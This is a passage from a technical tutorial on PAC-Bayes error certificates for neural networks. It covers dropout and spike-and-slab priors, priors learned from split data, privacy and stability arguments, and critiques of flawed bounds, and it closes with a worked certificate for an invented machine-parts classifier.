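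Narrowing the prior to 0.01 would have increased the penalty. The remaining 3,005 nats imply that the weights had a root-mean-square change of about 0.041, which would have contributed about 50,000 nats with a prior of width 0.01. For a given posterior, the best single prior variance is σ_Q² plus the mean squared change, which here gives a width of 0.042, very close to the one they used. To reduce the penalty substantially, they had to add noise to the posterior, move the weights less, or change fewer of them.

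Safder and Kim restricted the changes by confining both P and Q to the same 50 random directions around the weights learned from the first half of the data. They point out that confining only Q would have made the divergence infinite. They also used a very small learning rate, because at a normal one the movement alone added thousands of nats to the divergence. The divergence fell to 10.77 nats and the ceiling fell from 44.4% to 18.8%, at 90% confidence, even though the noisy classifier's error on the sample rose from about 7% to 17%.

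Their method also gives less noise to directions with large recent gradients, but this seems to have made little difference. When they shuffled the noise levels among the directions, the bound was 18.4%.

### Learning the drop rates

McAllester's Q is a *spike-and-slab distribution*: a weight is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a Gaussian (the slab). P and Q don't have to share a drop rate. If weight i has drop rate ρᵢ under Q and πᵢ under P, the patterns of zeros now differ and add a term of their own:

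KL(Q,P) = Σᵢ { kl(ρᵢ, πᵢ) + (1 − ρᵢ) · ½[(σ_Q² + Δᵢ²)/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²)] }

The binary kl term penalises changing the drop rate, and the other term is the earlier Gaussian divergence multiplied by the probability that the weight survives. The widths can also differ between weights. Only the πᵢ and the prior's centres and widths must be independent of the certification sample, so training may use that sample to tune every ρᵢ.

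The formula in the main text of Hayou and colleagues' paper contains a misprint. It divides the squared change by the *posterior* variance, although the next sentence refers to the "prior variance". Their appendix and Sakamoto and Sato (2022), *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, both use the prior variance. The two versions agree when the prior and posterior have equal widths. But if the posterior is twice as wide as the prior, the misprinted version makes the penalty for the change four times too small, and the resulting certificate could be invalid.

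Learning a separate drop rate for every weight can make the penalty large. Moving one rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.044 nats, but doing so for a million weights adds about 44,000. If dropout instead acts on 1,000 whole units, moving all of their rates adds 44 nats. If the prior drop rate is exactly 0, the penalty is infinite again whenever Q gives dropping the weight any positive probability.

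Spike-and-slab priors are most useful when training permanently removes weights from a network. Sakamoto and Sato studied "winning tickets", small subnetworks that train well on their own from their original starting weights. A purely Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights penalises every removal. With σ = 0.01, replacing a weight of 1.00 with noise around zero adds 5,000 nats to the penalty. Under a spike-and-slab prior with a drop rate of 0.1, removing the same weight adds −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

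Even so, the total penalty can be large if the prior carries no information about which weights Q will remove. If P drops each weight with probability 0.9 and Q removes exactly 90% of them, each removed weight adds 0.105 nats and each kept weight adds 2.3, for a total of about 325,000 nats over a million weights. Hayou and colleagues used a more informative prior, based on a mask found with separate data. Weights outside the mask had a 0.0001 probability of surviving, and weights inside it were almost certain to survive. For a million weights, following that mask exactly would add only about 180 nats, while restoring a single removed weight would add 9.2. They obtained the certificates in their main experiments without training the posterior drop rates, so learning these rates may not be worth the effort.

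### Frozen weights and weights on a grid

Gaussian noise is unnecessary if fine-tuning leaves the weights alone and learns only the drop rates. In the example, the weight stays at 1.00, and both P and Q put all their probability on 0 and 1.00. The divergence is just

KL(Q,P) = Σᵢ kl(ρᵢ, πᵢ)

with one term per switch. If the prior drop rate is 0.1, switching a unit off for good costs 2.3 nats and keeping it on for good costs 0.105. Hayou and colleagues analysed this form of fine-tuning for linear regression. When the features are uncorrelated, minimising the bound tends to keep a weight if the new data agree with its sign and to drop it if they disagree. This is a limited kind of fine-tuning, since a useful weight of the wrong size stays the wrong size. The frozen weights must also come from data outside the certification sample.

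Another way to make P and Q overlap is to round the weights to a grid. If the grid has steps of 0.01, both 1.00 and 1.01 lie on it, and a prior that gives some probability to every grid point has a finite divergence from any Q on the grid. In a sense, every network's weights already lie on a grid, because computers store them with finite precision. But a uniform prior over all 32-bit patterns would add 22 nats per weight to the penalty.

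McAllester's tutorial calculates the penalty for coarser grids. With b bits per weight and d weights, a uniform prior gives a penalty of bd ln 2, which is 5.5 million nats for a million 8-bit weights. A prior that favours sparse vectors gives a much smaller penalty of ln d + s(ln d + b ln 2) if only s weights are nonzero. The same formula applies to *changes* from the pre-trained weights. Changing 20 weights out of a million, with 8 bits for each change, gives a penalty of about 401 nats. This approach also certifies a single network without noise, and description-length certificates for language models are based on it.

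### Can a certificate compare masks alone?

*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (Dhayalkar, 2025) gives a PAC-Bayes bound for dropout that seems to avoid all these drawbacks. P and Q are distributions over masks only, and the trained weights do not appear in the divergence. Dhayalkar trained four networks on standard image datasets with a drop rate of 0.2 and sampled 200 masks from each. The reported divergence was "effectively zero", and the test loss was below the bound every time. For one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the test loss was 0.525 and the bound was 0.540.

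But a mask defines a classifier only when applied to weights, and Dhayalkar applied the masks to weights trained on the same data used to compute the bound's empirical loss. The prior over *networks* therefore depends on the sample, which is the same mistake as centring P on the finished weights. If this were allowed, the bound would imply that any network trained with dropout on MNIST's 60,000 training images has a test loss within about 0.005 of its training loss, however badly it had overfitted. Using the pre-trained weights in P instead would make the prior valid, but the supports of the prior and posterior would no longer match, so the divergence would again be infinite.

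The test losses don't make the argument valid. They show that these particular masked networks hardly overfitted, which is easier when a network has learned little. The largest network had a test loss of 3.11 on a ten-class problem, worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving every class equal probability. These losses are also cross-entropies, which the theorem doesn't cover unless they are capped.

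The zero divergence is also doubtful. Dhayalkar describes the prior as uniform over masks, which means a drop rate of 0.5. A posterior with a drop rate of 0.2 diverges from that prior by 0.19 nats per weight, or roughly 179,000 nats across the MNIST network's about 930,000 weights. The bound would then add 1.2 to the training loss instead of 0.005. If the prior had the same drop rate as the posterior, the divergence would be zero, but the weights would still depend on the sample.

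*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) gives a valid bound on the average gap between training error and true error for networks with dropout, drop-connect or Gaussian noise. The average is over all the datasets that could have been drawn, and the bound uses quantities that depend on the unknown data distribution, so it doesn't give the engineers a limit on the true error of the particular network they trained on their 10,000 photographs.

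## Building the prior from data

The examples so far centred the prior on pre-trained weights close to the fine-tuned ones. Suppose the engineers had instead trained the machine-parts network from random starting weights and centred P on those. If each of a million weights moved by 0.05 during training, McAllester's formula with a drop rate of 0.1 and σ = 0.01 gives a divergence of about 11 million nats, whereas a 5% ceiling allows about 505. Wider noise alone could not reduce the divergence enough, because σ would have to be about 1.5, thirty times the distance each weight moved.

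*Information on trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of the prior's centre in an experiment with Gaussian noise on the last layer of a deep network. A prior centred on zero gave an upper bound of 41.7, and a prior centred on pre-trained weights gave 0.153. Both cases used the same data and had a risk of 0.078 on held-out examples.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, note that setting Q equal to P makes the penalty zero, but a P chosen without any data usually classifies badly. Training Q on the data usually moves it far from P, so the penalty is large. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) examines how good the prior has to be for a useful bound. In a simple version of the argument, if Q puts all its probability on some set of networks, KL(Q,P) is at least −ln P(set). To keep the KL within 505 nats, P must give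 that set a probability of at least e⁻⁵⁰⁵. For a network with a million weights, 505 nats is only about 0.0005 nats per weight. The engineers therefore need a P that reflects fairly accurately where training will end, and they can learn this from some of their labelled photographs.

### Splitting the data

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed learning priors from data in 2007. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a version in which the final network still trains on everything. For the machine-parts network, with a prior fraction α of 0.5, it works as follows:

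1. Split the 10,000 photographs at random into 5,000 for the prior and 5,000 for certification.
2. Fine-tune the pre-trained network on the prior photographs and centre P on the result. Choose P's noise scale and drop rate without looking at the certification photographs.
3. Continue training on all 10,000 photographs and centre Q on the final weights.
4. Measure r(Q) on the 5,000 certification photographs only, and use m = 5,000 throughout the bound.

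This satisfies the theorem's conditions because P only needs to be independent of the sample used to evaluate the empirical error, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains. Once the prior photographs are fixed, P is fixed too, and the certification photographs are still independent draws. Q may depend on all 10,000 photographs, as before.

An easy mistake in step 4 is to average the error over all 10,000 photographs, or divide the penalty by 10,000, which counts examples already used to train P. The split must also keep photographs of the same machine part together, or the certification sample will contain near-copies of the prior's training data.

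Any trained component that P and Q share must likewise be learned only from data outside the certification sample. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) gives the example of a frozen feature extractor beneath a trainable last layer. Pre-trained weights fail this condition if the pre-training data included the certification photographs.

### How much data to give the prior

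A larger α usually brings P closer to Q, but it also reduces m, the number of certification examples by which the penalty is divided. Increasing α therefore tightens the bound only if the divergence shrinks faster than m does.

Recall the case in which the divergence from the pre-trained weights was 405 nats, the noisy network got 1% of the sample wrong, and the ceiling was 6.9%. If the error stays at 1% and δ at 0.05, the divergence must fall below the following values to improve on that ceiling:

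| Prior fraction α | Certification examples m | Divergence that gives a 6.9% ceiling | Ceiling with zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 405 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 322 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 199 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 34 | 2.7% |

For Gaussian noise of fixed width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the centres of P and Q. That distance must be less than about 70% of its value with P centred on the pre-trained weights when α = 0.5, and less than about 29% when α = 0.9. The last column shows the lowest bound that even a perfect prior could achieve.

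No value of α is best for every problem. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compared different amounts of prior data on six datasets and found that the best amount may depend on the dataset. It also reports promising results from setting aside a small part of the prior data to validate the prior. Engineers can list several values of α in advance and report the best result, since five values add only ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the penalty.

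One can also use each half of the data to build a prior for the other half. A peer review published by NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, outlines this idea. P₁ comes from the first half and P₂ from the second, and there is still only one posterior. Applying the binary-kl bound to each half with δ/2 and averaging gives

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q,P₁) + KL(Q,P₂) + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ)] / n

where r(Q) is now the error on all n examples. The empirical error uses the full sample, but there are two divergences to add up. If they are equal, the penalty is about the same as with a single split.

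### Can data be necessary?

Splitting the data lets us build a prior without knowing the distribution of photographs. Someone who knew the distribution could average Q over all the samples that could have been drawn and use the result as P. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the *oracle prior*. For a simplified bound that is linear in the empirical error and the divergence, no other prior chosen before the sample is drawn makes the bound lower in expectation.

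Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior learned from part of the data can do even better. Let I be the average divergence of Q from the oracle prior, and let I_α be its average divergence from the best prior that one could choose after seeing a random fraction α of the data. The data-dependent prior gives an expected bound at least as low as the oracle's exactly when

I_α + α ln(1/δ) ≤ (1 − α) I

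With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, building the prior from half the data must reduce the average divergence to more than 1.5 nats below half its original value. This is most likely when some examples influence the final weights much more than others, because the prior can then capture their effect.

Their example is a linear classifier with 1,000 input dimensions of pure noise. It makes one pass over 100 examples with a step size of 1/t, so the first example has 100 times the influence of the last. They report that the expected bound is above 1 with the oracle prior and about 0.15 with the best prior based on the first 24 examples. With the settings printed in their appendix, however, their formula gives a lower limit of about 0.32 for the oracle prior rather than the stated 1.1, probably because of a misprint in the noise variance. The data-dependent prior still gives a smaller bound under these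 settings.

The result is about expected values of one kind of bound, and both priors it compares require knowledge of the true distribution. It doesn't guarantee that splitting the data will help with a particular network, so Dziugaite and colleagues also ran experiments.

The experiments used three networks, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each prior was a Gaussian centred on the weights from a run on the first α fraction of the data. The run on the full dataset started from the same weights and processed those examples first, in the same order, which kept the two sets of weights closer together. All three networks had their lowest error bounds at some α above zero. The best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound. Training to a lower training error loosened the bound, apparently because the extra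 steps moved the weights in ways that the prior could not predict.

In a second set of experiments, they trained Q by minimising the bound itself. With α = 0, a fully connected network on MNIST had a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. With α = 0.7, the error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of colour photographs, the best α was around 0.9, which gave an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%.

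Since the true distribution is unknown, the experiments used extra data, not normally available, to approximate the oracle priors. Once α reached 0.4, the extra data no longer brought the prior's centre closer to the final weights. In these experiments, knowing the distribution would therefore have helped little over an ordinary split with enough prior data.

With α = 0.9, however, most of the learning happens before certification starts. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) attributes the strength of existing data-dependent bounds almost entirely to the prior's low error on unseen data. García-Pérez and colleagues likewise consider the approach equivalent to a train–test split on tasks like CIFAR-10.

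### Optimising the prior on the certification sample

Learning both P and Q from all 10,000 photographs, without a split, would invalidate the standard PAC-Bayes bound, which requires P to be independent of the data used to compute the bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* that an existing training method was learning the prior from the full training set in this way.

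Entropy-SGD looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. It maximises a quantity called local entropy, which we can write, up to a constant, as

F(w) = ln E[exp(−τ r(w′))]

where w′ is a Gaussian draw centred on w and τ is a positive number that sets how strongly low loss counts. To see the connection with PAC-Bayes, fix P as this Gaussian and minimise τ r(Q) + KL(Q,P) over Q, as in Catoni's bounds. The best Q is P reweighted by exp(−τ r(w′)), known as a Gibbs posterior, and the minimum value is −F(w). So far, this is legitimate. But Entropy-SGD then moves w to make F(w) larger, and w is the centre of the prior.

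Dziugaite and Roy report that available implementations of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on random labels, as did the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the engineers replace every label with a coin flip, both in the sample and in future data, so that every network has a true error of 50%. Entropy-SGD finds weights that fit all 10,000 random labels. The prior is centred on a network that has memorised the sample, so Q can fit the labels while staying close to it. If KL(Q,P) is 10 nats, the usual formula with δ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the true error, even though that error is 50%.

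The mistake is in the second step of the proof. The basic inequality in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* remains valid when the prior depends on the sample, but the limit of 2√m on the exponential moment no longer applies. The proof must instead use the average of e^φ over samples and over weights drawn from each sample's own prior. If those weights fit every random label, φ is 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931 nats, whereas ln(2√m) is 5.3. With the correct value, the bound on the error rate is just above 50%, as it should be for random labels.

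This suggests a test for any method that learns its prior on the certification sample: run the entire procedure, including the choice of prior, on random labels. With two equally likely classes, a valid error bound falls below 50% with probability at most δ. Passing doesn't prove that the method is valid, but the test is more demanding than checking the bound against test error on real labels. Dhayalkar's mask-only bound never fell below the test error on real labels, although its prior depended on the sample.

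### Private priors

The sample can legitimately be reused to choose the prior, but each way of doing so needs something to replace the lost independence between prior and sample. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) use *differential privacy*. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen this way can reflect general patterns in the photographs but cannot depend much on any single photograph.

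If an ε-differentially private procedure chooses P from all m certification examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q,P) + ln(4√m/δ)] / m + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

Reusing the data adds the last two terms and slightly increases the quantity inside the first logarithm. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the two terms add about 0.0065 when ε = 0.1, as much as 65 nats of divergence would. When ε = 1, they add about 0.51, so the upper bound on the error rate is at least 40% even if the network makes no errors on these photographs and Q equals P.

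An ε of 0.1 severely limits what the prior can learn. One way to choose its centre privately is to draw a single weight vector from a Gibbs posterior proportional to a fixed base distribution times exp(−τ r(w)). For a loss between 0 and 1, this draw is (2τ/m)-differentially private, so τ can be at most 500 here. At τ = 500, reducing a network's error by one percentage point makes it only e⁵, or about 150, times more likely relative to the base distribution. With a million weights, mediocre networks may outnumber better ones by so much that the draw still selects a mediocre one.

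Drawing exactly from a Gibbs posterior is also impractical for large networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, produces approximate draws, but these may not satisfy the privacy condition. Dziugaite and Roy showed that a Gaussian prior can still give a valid bound if its centre is close enough to a private one. The engineers would have to prove that it is, and running the noisy algorithm for a long time does not prove it. Their experiments show that such bounds can be nonvacuous where other distribution-dependent bounds are vacuous.

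### Stable algorithms and stable priors

Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues relied on a different kind of stability in 2018. Suppose that replacing one training example can never move the learned weight vector by more than a distance β. The learned weights then stay close to their average over all possible samples, and that average is a legitimate centre for P because it depends only on the distribution of the data. Nobody needs to calculate it. If P and Q both have Gaussian noise of width σ, then, except with probability δ,

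KL(Q,P) ≤ (mβ²/(2σ²)) · (1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))²

This limit replaces the divergence in the bound, and the total failure probability becomes 2δ. With m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.01, keeping the limit below 505 nats requires β to be at most about 0.0014 for the whole weight vector. For some regularised linear classifiers, β is provably of order 1/m, so the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Proving such a small β for a deep network is much harder. Observing that the weights barely moved in a few trials isn't enough, because the condition covers every possible replacement.

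Awasthi, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, point out that this prior depends on the distribution but not on the sample. They study priors P_S that are a deterministic function of the sample S. Their most general bound makes no assumptions about that function, but it includes a term for the number of different priors it can produce. Let N be the number of distributions needed so that, for any 2m examples, the prior from every subset of m lies within a of one of them. The distance here is the *max-divergence*, the largest possible value of ln(P_S(w)/P(w)). The bound is then

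R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + O(√([D + a + ln N + ln(D/δ)] / m))

where D is the larger of KL(Q,P_S) and 2, and O hides a constant factor. The additional terms are a and ln N. This is essentially a union bound over priors.

If replacing one example changes the prior by at most ε in max-divergence, a single distribution is enough, with a = εm. This adds ε inside the square root. For ε = 0.1, that alone contributes about 0.32 times the hidden constant, much more than the corresponding terms in Dziugaite and Roy's bound. A refined version replaces ε with ε² and adds further terms, but it assumes that the prior gives every predictor at least a fixed probability η. There can be at most 1/η such predictors, so this version doesn't directly cover a continuous weight space.

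Gaussian priors are also a problem. The max-divergence between two Gaussians with the same width and different centres is infinite, however close the centres are, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one direction. Awasthi and colleagues also give a bound based on total differences in probability, which stay finite. But this bound multiplies its penalty by the Rademacher complexity of the entire set of networks, which measures how well they can fit random labels. This complexity is usually high for large networks, which makes the bound vacuous.

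### Trainable priors

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, train the prior and posterior together on the same data, but they leave the prior's centre at the initial weights. Only its variance is trainable, either one value for the whole network or one for each of k layers. For a fixed prior with variances λ, their bound on the expected loss is

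r(Q) + [ln(1/δ) + KL(Q,P_λ)] / (γm) + γK(λ)

Here r(Q) is the average loss. The loss may be unbounded, so this bound can cover cross-entropy. γ lies between preset limits γ₁ and γ₂, and K(λ) limits how far the sample loss can underestimate the true loss for networks drawn from the prior.

To allow λ to depend on the data, the proof covers the permitted variances with a fine grid, applies a union bound to the grid points, and accounts for the rounding error. This adds a correction of

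(k/(γ₁m)) · (1 + ln(… γ₁m/k))

where the dots stand for constants that depend on the number of weights and the permitted ranges. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues treat the logarithm as almost constant and conclude that the correction is small if k is much smaller than m. But the logarithm can be large. With a million weights of typical size 0.1, their range of prior variances, γ₁ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the correction is at least 0.008 for one variance and at least 0.15 for twenty. For a single variance and a bounded loss, it is simpler to list 1,000 values in advance, which adds 6.9 nats to the penalty.

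This approach avoids the problem with Entropy-SGD. A few variances cannot encode 10,000 random labels, and because the prior's centre is fixed, moving the weights to memorise those labels still adds to the divergence. The fixed centre also means that the method cannot bring a distant prior closer to the final weights.

The number that the training code minimises is still not a certificate, because it leaves out the correction and uses an estimate of K(λ) from random draws and the training data, while the theorem needs a true upper limit. A strict certificate would have to allow for the estimation error. An optional second training stage drops the divergence from the objective to fit the data better. Engineers would then have to recompute the bound for the final weights, and it could be much higher. The main goal of the work was good test accuracy with less tuning, and the method roughly matched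 carefully tuned standard training.

### Localised priors

A *localised prior* concentrates on networks with low risk. In the version that Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor studied in 2013, P is proportional to a base distribution times exp(−τR(w)), where R(w) is the true risk, and Q is the Gibbs posterior with the empirical risk in its place. P is unknown but doesn't depend on the sample, so it is a valid prior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

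kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [τ√((2/m) ln(2√m/δ)) + τ²/(2m) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m

The first two terms replace the divergence. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.01 for τ = 1,000. For τ = 10,000 it is about 0.54, so the upper bound on the error rate is at least 42%.

Dziugaite and Roy explain why this bound cannot be tight for a posterior that fits the data closely. Apart from the empirical error, the bound depends on the data only through τ, so at a given τ the penalty is the same for real and random labels. If Q can memorise random labels at that τ, the penalty must be large enough for the bound to hold on them, so it is equally large for real labels. Certifying a low error at high τ therefore requires a penalty that is higher for random labels.

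*Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a localised prior for modern networks that needs no separate data. Its certificates cover image classification, fine-tuned language models and image segmentation. At ImageNet scale, they are typically within three percentage points of the test error. ImageNet has more than a million labelled photographs, so these experiments are much larger than those on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

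The abstract describes the prior as "softly concentrated near parameters favored during standard training". Whether the certificates are valid depends on how those parameters are chosen. If the prior P is defined using the true risk, as in Lever and colleagues' work, it is independent of the sample. But P is then unknown, so the proof needs a computable upper bound on the divergence from it. If P is built using weights or losses from the certification sample, the bound must account for that dependence, for example with one of the privacy, stability or covering terms above.

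The theory behind the method relies on *neural tangent kernel* assumptions, under which a very wide network changes so little in training that it behaves like a linear model around its starting weights. Under these assumptions, the bound shrinks as networks get wider and datasets grow. This explains how the penalty could be small, but does not by itself make the prior independent of the sample. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* requires the starting point of the linear approximation to be independent of the sample, and notes that a starting point fitted to the same sample needs an additional argument. The linear approximation may also be inaccurate for a fine-tuned network of ordinary width.

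The three-point gap shows that the certificates are close to the test error, but an invalid formula could come as close on real labels. Before relying on a certificate, an auditor should identify the term that accounts for the reuse of data, check that that term's assumptions hold for the actual network, and run the procedure on random labels.

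## Computing the certificate step by step

The machine-parts engineers can now compute a certificate, because they have a valid way to learn a prior and noise that keeps the penalty finite. The steps below use one running example, with invented error rates and distances between weights.

### Choices to fix in advance

Before anyone looks at the certification photographs, the engineers write down:

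- **The split.** They have n = 10,000 labelled photographs and choose a prior fraction α of 0.5. A random half trains the prior and the other m = 5,000 photographs form the certification sample. Pictures of the same part stay in the same half.
- **The noise.** P and Q both use McAllester's dropout noise, with a drop rate ρ of 0.1 and Gaussian noise of width σ = 0.01 on every surviving weight.
- **The failure probabilities.** They allow δ = 0.05 for an unlucky sample of photographs and δ′ = 0.01 for unlucky random draws when they measure the noisy network's error.
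- **The loss.** The certificate will cover the error rate, whatever loss they use in training.

If the engineers want to try several values of σ, ρ or α, they list them all now. An auditor can't tell from the final number whether they chose σ before or after seeing the certification photographs, so a dated record helps.

### Training the prior

The engineers fine-tune the pre-trained network on the 5,000 prior photographs in the ordinary way and centre P on the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the prior overfits easily, so they used dropout while training it. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) set aside 1% of the prior's data (50 photographs in our example) to check the prior during training, and later returned these examples to the posterior's training set.

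The engineers must also decide when to stop training the prior's centre. Dziugaite and colleagues picked the number of training steps from a preset list to bring the centre as close as possible to the final weights. Those weights depend on the certification data, so the researchers accounted for this choice with a union bound over the list, which added a negligible amount to the certificate.

### Training the posterior

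Q starts at P. On each training step, the code draws a network from Q, computes its loss on a batch of photographs and adjusts the centre of Q. To let gradients through the noise, it writes the random weights as

w = z · (θ + σV)

where θ is the trained value of a weight, V is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian and z is the zero or one from the dropout mask. Once the code has drawn z and V, w is an ordinary function of θ, so backpropagation works as usual. This is the *reparameterisation trick*. It can also train the width of the noise. In that case, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues write the width as ln(1 + eˢ) and train s, which keeps the width positive.

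Learning the drop rates is harder because z jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Estimating the effect of each switch separately would require a huge number of passes through the network. Hayou and colleagues instead train with Gumbel–Softmax, which replaces each switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the drop rate. The certificate must still use exact zeros and ones, because those define the Q in the KL divergence.

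The training loss also has to be smooth. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no predicted labels, so the error rate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute is capped cross-entropy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues treat any probability below p_min = 0.00001 as p_min, then divide the loss by ln(1/p_min), about 11.5, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1.

### Which objective to minimise

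Let r be the average loss of the noisy network and K the penalty term, [KL(Q,P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m. The exact upper bound, kl⁻¹(r, K), has no closed form, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train on expressions that are never below it. In October 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues added two tighter expressions, the Tighter Refined Pinsker (TRP) and Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin (RTS) bounds. The table shows each expression evaluated at r = 0.05 and K = 0.0376, the values our example will reach.

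| Bound | Formula | Value | Nats worth one point of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | r + √(K/2) | 18.7% | 27 |
| Quadratic | (√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 16.0% | 34 |
| TRP | Quadratic, with K(1 − r) in place of K | 15.5% | 34 |
| RTS | r + K + √(2rK) | 14.9% | 44 |
| Exact | kl⁻¹(r, K) | 13.3% | 53 |

The last column matters most for training. Near these values, accepting an extra percentage point of loss lowers the classic bound if it reduces KL(Q‖P) by more than 27 nats, but it lowers the exact bound only if the reduction exceeds 53 nats. Minimising the classic bound therefore keeps Q too close to P.

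Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested the classic and quadratic objectives and a third with an adjustable parameter λ between 0 and 2:

r/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2))

At the best λ, this bound equals the quadratic bound. In their experiments, however, it usually gave lower test errors and higher ceilings. They started λ at 1 and updated it gradually, which may explain the difference. At λ = 1, one point of loss counts as much as 50 nats in our example.

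On MNIST, the quadratic objective gave lower error ceilings than the classic one. On CIFAR-10, the classic objective sometimes did better, with a ceiling of 16.7% against 18.1% for a 15-layer network whose prior used 70% of the data. The classic objective's heavier penalty on KL divergence is a more likely reason than the size of the loss. The KL divergence under the classic objective was roughly a tenth of that under the quadratic one, so Q had barely moved from the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the classic bound is tighter when the true loss exceeds 1/4, but the bounded cross-entropy used in these objectives was only about 0.06.

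García-Pérez and colleagues also showed how to train on the exact bound. Although kl⁻¹ has no formula, its gradient does. If q is the current ceiling, the gradient points in the same direction as

[ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) − ln(r/q)] ∇r + ∇K

so the code can find q numerically on each step and insert it here. They compared this method with the quadratic and RTS objectives on MNIST, using priors centred on random weights:

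| Ceiling on the error rate | Quadratic | RTS | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on bounded cross-entropy | 42.5% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Rescaling the loss to match the error rate | 34.5% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| Also tuning the weight of the KL term | 31.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The exact objective came second in the first row because it minimised an upper bound on cross-entropy. The error rate in these runs was about 3.5 times the bounded cross-entropy, so every objective gave the loss too little weight relative to the penalty. Rescaling mostly fixed this, and with the weight of the KL term tuned as well, the choice of objective made no difference.

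The engineers can tune that weight freely, since it only affects Q, but lowering it too far makes the certificate worse. With a learned prior on MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that a much smaller weight reduced the noisy network's test error only from 1.04% to 1.01%, while the certified upper bound on that error rose from 1.55% to 2.96%.

When training ends, the engineers discard the value of the objective and compute the exact bound for the error rate.

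### Computing the penalty

In the invented example, training on all 10,000 photographs moves the centre of Q a distance ‖Δ‖ = 0.2 from the centre of P. For a million weights, that is about 0.0002 each. McAllester's formula gives

KL(Q,P) = 0.9 × 0.2² / (2 × 0.01²) = 180 nats

The confidence term, ln(2√5,000/0.05), is 7.9 nats, so K = 187.9/5,000 = 0.0376.

### Measuring the noisy network's error

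The engineers can't average the error over every possible mask and noise value, so they estimate r(Q) from random draws. Suppose the noisy network gets 5.0% of the certification photographs wrong in these draws. The true average could be slightly higher, and the certificate has to allow for that.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a correction that goes back to Langford and Caruana. If r̂ is the average error over T independent draws from Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ′,

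r(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(r̂, ln(2/δ′)/T)

With T = 150,000 and δ′ = 0.01, the second argument is 0.000035, and the corrected error is 5.19%. The correction grows quickly with fewer draws:

| Random draws T | Corrected error on the sample | Final ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| 150,000 | 5.2% | 13.5% |

In the original version, each draw is one set of weights that classifies the whole sample, so 150,000 draws and 5,000 photographs require 750 million classifications. Running through the certification sample 30 times, with fresh noise for every photograph on each pass, requires only 150,000. The results are independent and their expected average is r(Q). The same inequality applies because it does not require every result to have the same chance of being an error.

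The code must draw a new mask for each photograph. If it uses one mask for all 5,000 photographs, T is 1 and the corrected error is 99.7%.

### Inverting the binary kl

The engineers now need the largest q for which kl(0.0519, q) is at most 0.0376. It lies between 0.0519 and 1, so they test the midpoint, 0.526. The binary kl there is 0.54, which is above 0.0376, so they keep the lower half of the interval. The next midpoints, 0.289 and 0.170, are also too high, and 0.111 is too low. After 20 halvings, the interval is less than a millionth wide. They report its upper end so that rounding cannot make the ceiling too low.

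The result is 13.5%, compared with 13.3% without the sampling correction. The two failure probabilities add up to 0.06, so the engineers can state with 94% confidence that the noisy network gets at most 13.5% of new photographs wrong, provided they come from the same distribution. For comparison, a plain held-out test of a fixed network with 5% error on the same 5,000 photographs would give an upper bound on the error below 6%.

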